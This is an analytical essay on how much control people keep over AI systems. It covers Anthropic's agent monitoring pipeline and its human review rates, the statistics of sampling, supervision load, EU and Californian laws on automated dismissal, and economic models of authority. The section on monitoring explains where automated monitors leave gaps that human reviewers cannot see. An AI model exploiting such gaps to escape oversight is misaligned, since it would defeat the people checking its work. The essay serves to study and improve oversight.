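Three months later, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applied the scale to the company's own work. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. None of the measured work had reached AL5. Anthropic based these self-reported figures on internal records such as Slack messages and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

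The word "leads" suggests more authority than the definition gives the AI. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, explains it as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. An AI at AL4 could make such decisions, but the level doesn't require it. On Epoch AI's definition, a person makes the request, can change the course of the work and approves the output, so that person still sets the goal, makes the final decision and can stop the machine. Most of the power to define the tasks passes to the AI at AL4.

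The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate how much the work changed, because the scale has only whole levels. Suppose ten equally large tasks would score 3.4 on a finer scale in February and 3.6 in August. Rounding would move every task from 3 to 4, so the share of work that AI "leads" would rise from zero to 100 per cent even though each task improved only slightly. The scale could also hide large improvements that stay within a level.

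People can use an AI for a task without letting it lead. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it.

Outsiders have had some access to the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers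 at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

### Fifty cases a week

If people supervise the work at AL4, it matters how much of it they can see. Mint also gives Anthropic's figures for the company's most-used internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Software checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent cases go to people.

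Thirty thousand agents running all week produce about five million hours of activity. The 50 cases that people review that week amount to one for every 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years of work by a single agent. People at Anthropic see far more of the agents' work than this, because the employees who assign the tasks also look at the results. But those employees may see only the finished product, and an agent could do something dangerous along the way and still produce good code.

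The software therefore does nearly all of this monitoring, and people judge the cases it selects. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much the human reviewers can control, as with the X-rays that a program sends to a radiologist. If the monitor does not recognise a kind of misbehaviour, the reviewers will never see it, however carefully they read their 50 cases.

Reading a random sample of transcripts would help with common problems but not with rare ones. A rule of thumb in statistics applies when a sample of n cases contains no problems:

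highest plausible rate of problems ≈ 3 / n (with 95 per cent confidence)

If reviewers read 50 random transcripts and found nothing wrong, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 6 per cent. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, they would have to read 30,000 and again find nothing wrong. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or a week's work for 125 people. For rare and serious problems, a company has to rely on automated monitors, and its people can do more good by testing those monitors with planted examples than by reading more transcripts.

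Code review has come under similar pressure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But people may still have to read all that code, and if the hours for review stayed the same, they would have about an eighth as much time for each line.

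Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated reviewer now reads every proposed code change. When Anthropic tested this tool on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds something to human review. It would have missed the other two-thirds, which is a good reason to keep people involved, provided they can find some of the bugs the tool misses.

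### Choosing the next step

Much of research planning is deciding what to try next. *When AI builds itself* includes a test of whether Claude can do this better than a person. Anthropic took sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction and later corrected it. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

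The judge preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases. It preferred the suggestion from Mythos Preview, from April 2026, in 64 per cent. With 129 cases, chance could easily move either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had made a poor decision, and it warns that the result is not a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the judge then preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

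The two results can be combined to estimate how a model would do in ordinary work. Treat every moment as one of these two kinds, and let s be the share at which the researcher is about to go wrong:

share of moments where the model's step is better = 0.64 × s + 0.20 × (1 − s)

If researchers go wrong a quarter of the time, the model's suggestion is better in 31 per cent of cases. It is better in more than half only if researchers go wrong at least 68 per cent of the time. These estimates are rough, because most moments are probably neither clear mistakes nor strong moves, and a judge built from the same family of models may rate their suggestions too highly. But the estimates give no reason to let the model choose every step.

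Researchers seldom know when they are about to go wrong, so they can't consult the model only when they need its advice. But they might get some of the benefit by asking it for a second opinion before an expensive experiment.

Anthropic has gone further in a project that agents ran from beginning to end, proposing the hypotheses and designing every experiment. They studied whether a weak AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 in computing.

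However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents had wide authority over how to reach the goal but none over what the goal was or how to judge success. The method also did not transfer cleanly to the large models that the company sells. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

### When outsiders judge the research

All of these results come from a company that sells the agents. A small independent study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026), had less favourable results. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers that had not yet been published, so the models could not have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A further run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one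 of the papers had much the same outcome.

Two cases cannot establish how often agents fail. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to a question they had spent months on. But the agents failed at the stage where the planning and execution figures suggest that people matter most. They could write and run the experiments but could not produce research that an expert would accept. In Anthropic's project, by contrast, the agents could use a fixed score to see how well they were doing. An agent without such a score has to judge for itself whether an experiment has answered the question.

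In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction and with people setting the priorities. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had still needed a person to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

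This figure is self-reported and covers only successful tasks, some of which may have succeeded only because somebody intervened. An intervention might also be a single sentence or a complete change of plan, which imply very different amounts of human control. Even so, the figure fits the definition of AL4 better than AL5, because the agents did long stretches of work and people usually had to correct them before the end.

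### How much control workers want

Usage data show how people divide decisions with the tools they have, which may differ from how they would like to divide them. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about their preferences for 844 tasks that the workers did themselves. They also asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. Both groups used the researchers' Human Agency Scale, which runs in the opposite direction from Epoch AI's.

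| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The AI needs a person at a few key points |
| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The AI needs substantial human input to finish the task |
| H5 | The AI cannot do the task without continuous human involvement |

Workers felt positive about having AI agents take over 46 per cent of the tasks, even after the survey had asked them to consider losing their jobs or enjoying their work less. But they usually wanted to stay involved. Equal partnership was the most commonly desired level of human involvement in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary.

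The experts were judging what the technology required, while the workers were saying what they wanted, so the gap between their answers does not mean that one group was wrong. A translator may know that software can produce an acceptable draft and still prefer to write her own. The survey took place in early 2025, when agents were much less capable, so experts today would probably think fewer tasks need human involvement. The gap may have widened even if workers' wishes have not changed.

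Like Sheridan and Verplank's levels, the Human Agency Scale does not measure who is in charge. H3, equal partnership, does not specify who decides when the partners disagree. Workers who chose H3 may have pictured an assistant that listens to them, but their employers could provide something closer to a supervisor.

### Supervising several agents

A person can start a second agent while the first is still working, then a third. Researchers who study teams of robots, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, have a simple way to estimate how many machines one person can handle, called fan-out:

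number of agents = (time an agent can work alone / time each check takes) + 1

If an agent can work for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise five agents. If it can work for 40 minutes and still needs only five minutes of attention, one person can supervise nine. But an agent that works for twice as long usually produces more to check. If checking also takes twice as long, the person can still supervise only five agents.

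Data from Claude Code suggest how tight this limit could be. Each request from an expert produced about 3,200 words of output, which would take about 13 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the agent took ten minutes to write that much, a person who read everything could not keep up with even two agents. Much of the output doesn't need to be read, but someone running ten agents at once must be skipping most of it, and has to know which parts are safe to skip.

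Agents also need attention at irregular times. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait depends on the share of time the supervisor is already busy:

average wait = time per check × busy share / (1 − busy share)

When checks take five minutes, an agent waits an average of five minutes if the supervisor is busy half the time, and 45 minutes if the supervisor is busy 90 per cent of the time. A supervisor who seems to have a little time to spare may therefore already be holding up several agents.

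Experiments with other machines have found that performance can fall suddenly as one person takes on more of them. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain reported in 2007 that people redirecting simulated missiles in flight did markedly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. A programmer can usually take longer to answer a coding agent, but also has to remember what each agent is trying to do, and the agents may be working on different problems.

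Evidence from offices is newer and weaker. In March 2026, the *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of 1,488 US workers by researchers mostly from Boston Consulting Group. People whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight reported more mental fatigue than people whose tools needed little. Reported productivity rose with the number of AI tools people used, up to three, and then fell. The survey relied on workers' own reports, and people with demanding jobs may both use more tools and feel more tired, so it does not establish that supervision caused the fatigue.

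An overloaded supervisor can make agents wait for approval or approve their actions automatically. Waiting preserves the supervisor's control but wastes much of the time the agents were supposed to save. With automatic approval, the supervisor learns what the agents decided only after they have acted, if at all.

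## Laws that reserve workplace decisions to people

Legislators in the European Union and California have decided that software must not dismiss certain workers unless a person takes part. Their rules differ in which workers they protect and how much that person has to do.

In an invented example, Marta sorts parcels in a depot, where software counts the parcels each worker scans and turns the count into a score out of 100. After she scores below 40 for four weeks, the software recommends dismissing her. Her manager, Paul, sees her name, her score and two buttons, "approve" and "reject". He gets about 25 of these recommendations a month, and the software times how long he takes on each. He approves Marta's dismissal in thirty seconds without opening her file, which records that her scanner was faulty for two of the four weeks.

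Paul had formal authority, since he could have pressed the other button. But he knew nothing about Marta's work except the score, so the software had the real authority. Four laws might apply to a dismissal like this, depending on where Marta works and on what terms.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | People whose personal data an organisation processes under EU law | 25 May 2018 |
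| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People affected by high-risk AI systems, including many used to manage workers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms | 2 December 2026, in countries that have adopted it |
| California's SB 947 | Employees in California | 1 July 2027 |

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a job clearly qualifies. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Marta's employer would struggle to use these exceptions. A manager could make the decision, so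 automating it is hardly necessary, and regulators doubt that workers can freely refuse an employer's request for consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 that reject a literal reading of "solely", which would let Paul's click take the dismissal outside Article 22. The guidelines require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data, so a token gesture is not enough. They do not bind courts, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 when it found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to dismiss drivers for alleged fraud was little more than symbolic.

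Paul's approval would therefore probably break Article 22. The thirty seconds he took to sign are evidence of this, but not proof, because a manager who had gone through the file with Marta the week before might sign just as quickly.

Many employers buy such software from another company, so it may be unclear which of the two has made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed a similar problem in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. Had the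 Court ruled the other way, SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score on the ground that it had made no decision, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the score worked.

The case concerned credit, but the reasoning would probably apply to a software company that scores Marta for her employer. The Court gave no test for how much reliance is too much, and a high approval rate alone would not settle the question.

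In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The investigation followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed against the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber said its policies include human reviews, so the appeal may depend partly on what those reviews involved.

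The rule may also become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies use the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. This would remove one of the main objections to automating Marta's dismissal, although she could still ask for a person to review it afterwards.

### The ability to oversee an AI system

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires employers and software companies to make oversight possible, but does not require a person to make each decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruiting, deciding on promotions and dismissals, allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or traits, and monitoring or evaluating workers. The list would cover Marta's software if it counts as AI. A points system like Target's probably would not count as AI, because the Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written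 by people.

Article 14 requires the company that develops the system to design it so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it starts using the system.

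Paul's thirty-second decision could satisfy both articles. The software has a reject button, and the employer may have trained Paul and authorised him to use it. A score alone might not give him enough information to interpret it, but the developer could fix that by adding a page of explanation, even if Paul never opened it. Neither article sets a minimum time for a decision or requires him to look at Marta's file. Her lawyer could argue that a manager working against a timer lacks the necessary support, but that argument is untested.

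Marta could not yet rely on these duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that buys its software early might therefore avoid the duties for years.

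### Closing a platform worker's account

Marta would have more protection if she delivered parcels through an app. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires "a human being" to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees and, unlike Article 22, has no exceptions for contracts or consent.

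The directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override the software, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a human contact. If the platform closes an account, it must give written reasons by the day the closure takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Fines for breaking these rules can reach the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

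The directive does not define "taken", so it is uncertain whether Paul would have taken the decision by approving it. But his approval alone would not be enough. The platform would also have to give Marta its reasons. She could then point out that her scanner had been faulty, and somebody would have to respond.

Most platform workers cannot use these rights yet. A directive generally binds private companies only once a country has written it into national law, and the deadline was 2 December 2026. Only four of the 27 member states met it (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia), according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published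 plans.

Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft law by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). A courier in Berlin can therefore use the GDPR against a platform but usually cannot use the directive. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting a directive on whistleblowers late. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for the directive on platform work, suspects some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken it.

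### California's corroboration rule

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, comes closest to regulating what Paul did in those thirty seconds. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives a start date of 1 January 2027, but this is probably a mix-up with a law on layoff notices that Newsom signed at about the same time.

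SB 947 bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate its output, as the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains. The reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person corroborated the output. If asked, it must describe the data it used about the employee.

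Paul would fail this test because he corroborated nothing. If he opened each file and spent ten minutes on it, reviewing 25 recommendations would take him about four hours a month instead of 13 minutes, but he would have found out about Marta's scanner. The dismissal at Andon Market, where staff could check a record of late arrivals, would probably have passed if the law had been in force.

However, a reviewer can corroborate the facts without considering whether they justify dismissal. If Marta's scanner had worked and her file had confirmed that she was slow, Paul could have dismissed her without asking whether the target was reasonable or whether more training would have helped.

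Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. *Robo Boss Rejection* (Karasik, 2025) reports that the bill would have required employers to give notice before using automated systems in decisions about things like pay, schedules and promotion. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also worried that limits on the use of customer ratings could stop companies from using automated tools to reward good workers.

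The new law covers only discipline and dismissal and excludes gig workers, as ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes. It therefore does not protect self-employed ride-hailing drivers.

### Decisions that need no signature

In Europe, by contrast, the strictest rule protects couriers who work through apps but not depot employees like Marta. In December 2025 the European Parliament, which cannot introduce laws itself, asked the Commission to propose a directive on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The directive would reserve decisions such as dismissal, discipline and pay changes to people. The Commission had begun consulting unions and employers that month on a Quality Jobs Act, which could include similar rules.

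A rule that applied only to dismissals would leave much of a manager's job open to software, even if it covered every worker. An employer could let software set the target that Marta missed, for example. Software can also penalise workers without dismissing them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna against Deliveroo, whose system gave couriers less access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. A manager could have decided every dismissal at Deliveroo without reviewing how the system restricted access to shifts.

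The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this. Platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing such systems or substantially changing them, and the representatives can bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for that expert. This gives workers a chance to influence how the software defines their tasks, but the platform still makes the decision.

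### Oversight that people cannot perform

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that people be free to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. His first objection is that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad recommendations and overrule good ones, as many of the experiments with recruiters, hiring managers and judges also found.

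Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes flawed algorithms look legitimate. A government agency can answer complaints about an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews its output, so it has less need to show that the algorithm is fit to use. Marta's employer might never have dared to let software dismiss people by itself, but with Paul's approval on record, it can describe every dismissal as a human decision.

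There is more evidence for the first objection than for the second, which depends on what organisations would have done without a reviewer. Some would have used better software or none at all, but others would have automated the decision anyway. If the Dutch regulator is right, Uber deactivated drivers for years even though it had no human reviewer to make the practice look respectable. Green was also writing about governments, which may need to appear legitimate more than a parcel depot does.

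### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person, such as a reviewer, can take the blame even if they had little control over what happened. She argues that this can protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

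One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because a light on the control panel showed only the command sent to the valve, not its actual position. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the designers had given them a misleading instrument.

Paul is in a similar position. If Marta sues, her employer can claim that he ignored his training, even though it gave him only a score and timed his decisions. He bears some blame because he could have opened the file. The EU and Californian rules limit his risk by placing their legal duties on companies, not individual reviewers, but they do not stop the employer from scapegoating him internally. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who do their job, which may not help a reviewer if the employer accuses them of failing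 to do it.

### How to get more from a human reviewer

Requirements for competence and authority address part of Green's criticism. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform may not punish Paul for rejecting a recommendation, so he has less reason to approve everything. But even with training and job security, he will not learn about a broken scanner if he never opens the file.

Employers can test whether reviewers look. Marta's employer could add 20 invented cases to Paul's queue, in each of which the file plainly contradicts the software. If he catches a share c of such errors, then

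chance that he approves all 20 = (1 − c)^20

If Paul catches 14 per cent of errors, the chance that he approves all 20 invented decisions is about 5 per cent. So if he does approve all 20, he probably catches fewer than one error in seven. It can take hundreds of real decisions to identify the best reviewers, but 20 invented ones are enough to identify someone who approves everything. None of the four laws requires such a test, but a regulator could ask for the results when an employer claims that its reviewers are competent.

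Green prefers institutional review. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that the planned human oversight works in practice. The public could then examine that evidence, and the agency would need democratic approval. The Platform Work Directive requires a weaker form of review. Platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. Evaluators might find that faulty scanners lower many workers' scores, and the employer could then correct all those scores at once. But a review of average results will miss mistakes that affect only one worker.

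Workers can point out those mistakes themselves if somebody is required to listen. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The respondents may not be typical, and a campaigning organisation ran the survey, but the result suggests that a review can correct many errors when the worker can contest the decision. Marta's appeal would give the reviewer relevant information that the software lacked, and overruling software tends to work best in such cases. Paul's approval added no information. The right to a review after the decision may therefore protect workers more than a required signature before it, although they can lose income while they wait.

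Having a human decision-maker can also be valuable even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate, because Marta can ask a manager for reasons and dispute them, and a court can question the manager under oath.

But it makes little sense to hold someone responsible for a decision they did not really control. Marta's employer could hold Paul responsible for whether he opened her file, and hold the executive who bought the software responsible for how it scores workers and why it times their managers.

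## Conditions under which authority would pass to machines

Paul treated Marta badly when he approved her dismissal without opening her file, but the choice may have been sensible for him, because reading it would have taken time and the software was usually right. Economists' models of this kind of choice help to explain when a person who has the right to decide will stop using that right.

### When it pays not to look

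In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes the one he likes best. She accepts it because she would gain nothing by refusing, and if she picked blindly she might choose a disastrous project. So whoever has the information has real authority, even though the boss always has the right to decide.

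A machine can take the subordinate's place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the warehouse owner needs a new supplier of valves and the best one is worth 1 to her. If she investigates, she finds it with probability 0.6, but investigating takes time and trouble equivalent to 0.15. The software finds its top-ranked supplier with probability 0.9. That supplier is worth α to her, which may be less than 1 because the ranking leaves out things she cares about, such as how the supplier handles returns. If she investigates and finds nothing, she can still take the software's choice.

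value of checking first = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9α − 0.15

value of accepting unchecked = 0.9α

| α | Checking first | Accepting unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.738 | 0.720 |
| 0.9 | 0.774 | 0.810 |

She should investigate if α is 0.8 and accept if it is 0.9, with the switch at about 0.83. Her formal authority is the same in both cases, since she still owns the warehouse and can reject any supplier. But above 0.83 the software has real authority over which supplier she uses.

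More generally, if she finds the best option with probability p, the machine finds its own with probability m, and checking costs c, then checking is worthwhile only if

p × (1 − m × α) > c

Starting from α = 0.8, any one of several small changes would make her stop checking. The software could find its supplier 95 per cent of the time instead of 90, checking could reduce her payoff by 0.17 instead of 0.15, or her own chance of success could fall from 0.6 to 0.5, perhaps because she is out of practice. If checking reduced her payoff by 0.35, she would accept even software whose choice was worth only half as much as the best one.

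The model assumes that the proposal is never worse than doing nothing. If the software might occasionally choose a supplier that would bankrupt her, a high average value is a poor reason for her to stop checking its choices.

Formal authority will probably pass to machines much later than real authority, if at all. Aghion and Tirole give two main reasons for a boss to hand over the right to decide. Employees make more effort when nobody can overrule them, and they value control enough to accept less pay for it. Neither reason applies to software, so the owner loses nothing by keeping her veto, even if she never uses it.

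Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without asking and the boss can step in later, at some loss to herself. If cancelling an order costs £500, she will cancel one that would lose her £2,000 but not one that would lose her £200. People who let an AI agent approve its own actions are in much the same position. They can still prevent the worst mistakes, but reversing the small ones is never worth the trouble, and those may add up.

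### Paying someone else to look

Most owners employ somebody to do the checking, and that person's effort may depend on who makes the final decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to study this. In the model, an AI finds the owner's best option with probability E. An employee learns about the options with probability e, which rises with effort, and then favours the one he likes best, which is worth α to the owner. A lorry driver, for example, may handle unusual roadworks better than the AI but prefer a route through a friend's town at lunchtime.

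value if the employee decides = e × α + (1 − e) × E

value if the AI decides = E + (1 − E) × e × α

If the AI has the final say, the employee's search matters only when the AI has found nothing, so he makes less effort. He also makes less effort as the AI improves, whoever decides. The table shows this for an invented case in which α is 0.9, the owner's favourite option gives the employee half the benefit of his own favourite, and his effort responds strongly to what he can gain. Without the AI, he would always learn about the options and the owner would get 0.9.

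| AI finds the best option | Employee's success rate if he decides | Value to the owner | Employee's success rate if the AI decides | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.800 | 50% | 0.725 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.860 | 20% | 0.836 |
| 95% | 53% | 0.924 | 5% | 0.952 |

The owner should give the AI the final say once it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time. But until it succeeds about 89 per cent of the time, she would do better with no AI at all, because its help is worth less than the effort people stop making when they have it. Athey and colleagues conclude that some employers might choose a less reliable AI to keep people working, or even one whose suggestions employees dislike. They give no example of a firm that has done so. The table probably exaggerates the effect, since the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment spent less time on each application with the better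 AI but were almost as accurate.

This model favors the AI by assuming that it pursues the owner's aims, while the employee has his own. An owner who cannot express her aims in a form software can use will get less than the table shows.

Even a diligent employee has limited attention. Gans (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, asked what would happen if human judgement got worse as people had to monitor more environments. In his sketch, people oversee situations with few environments to monitor, and machines have real authority over situations with many. This reverses the usual advice to let machines handle simple cases and leave complicated ones to people.

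### Machines above and below people in a firm

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, examine whole firms instead of single decisions. Their model belongs to the same family as the one Bloom and colleagues used, in which workers handle the problems they can and refer the rest to someone who knows more, here called a solver. If each worker can solve a share z of problems, and each question takes up a share h of a solver's working time, one solver can support

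number of workers = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

With z = 0.6 and h = 0.5, that is five workers. In the model, AI is software with a fixed level of knowledge. Firms can run many copies of it at once, so people's time is scarcer than computing power.

The result depends on how much the AI knows. Basic AI, which knows about as much as a worker, takes over routine work and moves some people up into problem-solving. Advanced AI, which knows about as much as a solver, answers workers' questions and pushes some former solvers down into routine work. The machine then ranks above these workers in the firm, since they bring it difficult problems and act on its answers. The most knowledgeable people still rank above the machine and handle the problems it can't solve, but only because the model assumes such problems exist.

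Ide and Talamàs also compare autonomous AI, which can do the work itself, with AI that can only give advice. If a worker can solve nothing alone, an AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, and each question takes half a unit of the AI's time, the worker asks about everything and produces 0.85 with either kind of AI. If the AI is autonomous, it could have produced 0.425 on its own in the time it spends helping him, so the firm has to pay that much for its time and the worker earns the other 0.425. If the AI can only advise, spare copies have no other use, so its time costs nothing and the worker earns the full 0.85.

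A rule that confined AI to giving advice would therefore help the least knowledgeable workers, but it would also reduce total output and lower the pay of the most knowledgeable. It would not necessarily keep workers in charge. The worker in the example does all the work himself but always follows the machine's advice, so the machine has real authority over the work.

Ide and Talamàs cite data on US job advertisements as evidence that firms already treat AI as a basic co-worker. In these data, advertisements for entry-level office work fell after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while those for executives rose. That fits the model, but interest rates were rising sharply at the same time, which also discourages hiring.

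Their model leaves out the difficulty of finding out whether an answer is right, because it assumes that everyone can see exactly how much everyone else, including the AI, knows.

### The cost of verification

Verification cost is the time, money and expertise a person needs to find out whether a machine's output is right. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that it will limit what firms can safely gain from AI. For each task they compare it with the cost of automating the task, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge increase. Their formula for verification is

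verification cost = checker's wage × time until the truth comes out / checker's experience

A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, but a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was a mistake, and someone remains answerable for it all that time. Experience makes checking faster because an expert can often foresee how things will turn out. But experts are paid more, and a checker who works twice as fast for three times the hourly wage raises the cost of checking by half.

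Comparing the two costs gives four zones. The names are theirs and the examples are invented.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: code that a thorough set of tests covers | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year investment plan |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: fitting a kitchen | Pure tacit zone: bringing on a future manager |

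Suppose an economy has 100 tasks. Machines can do 40 of them cheaply, and people can afford to verify 50, including 30 of those 40. That leaves 10 that machines could do unchecked. If computing gets cheaper and machines can do 80 tasks, while people can still afford to verify only 50, including 45 of those 80, machines could do 35 unchecked. Checked work has grown by half, while potential unchecked work has more than tripled. Catalini and colleagues summarise the danger as the difference between what machines can do and what people can verify, here 80 − 50 = 30. This understates the potential unchecked work by five tasks, because the 50 tasks people can verify include five that machines can't do.

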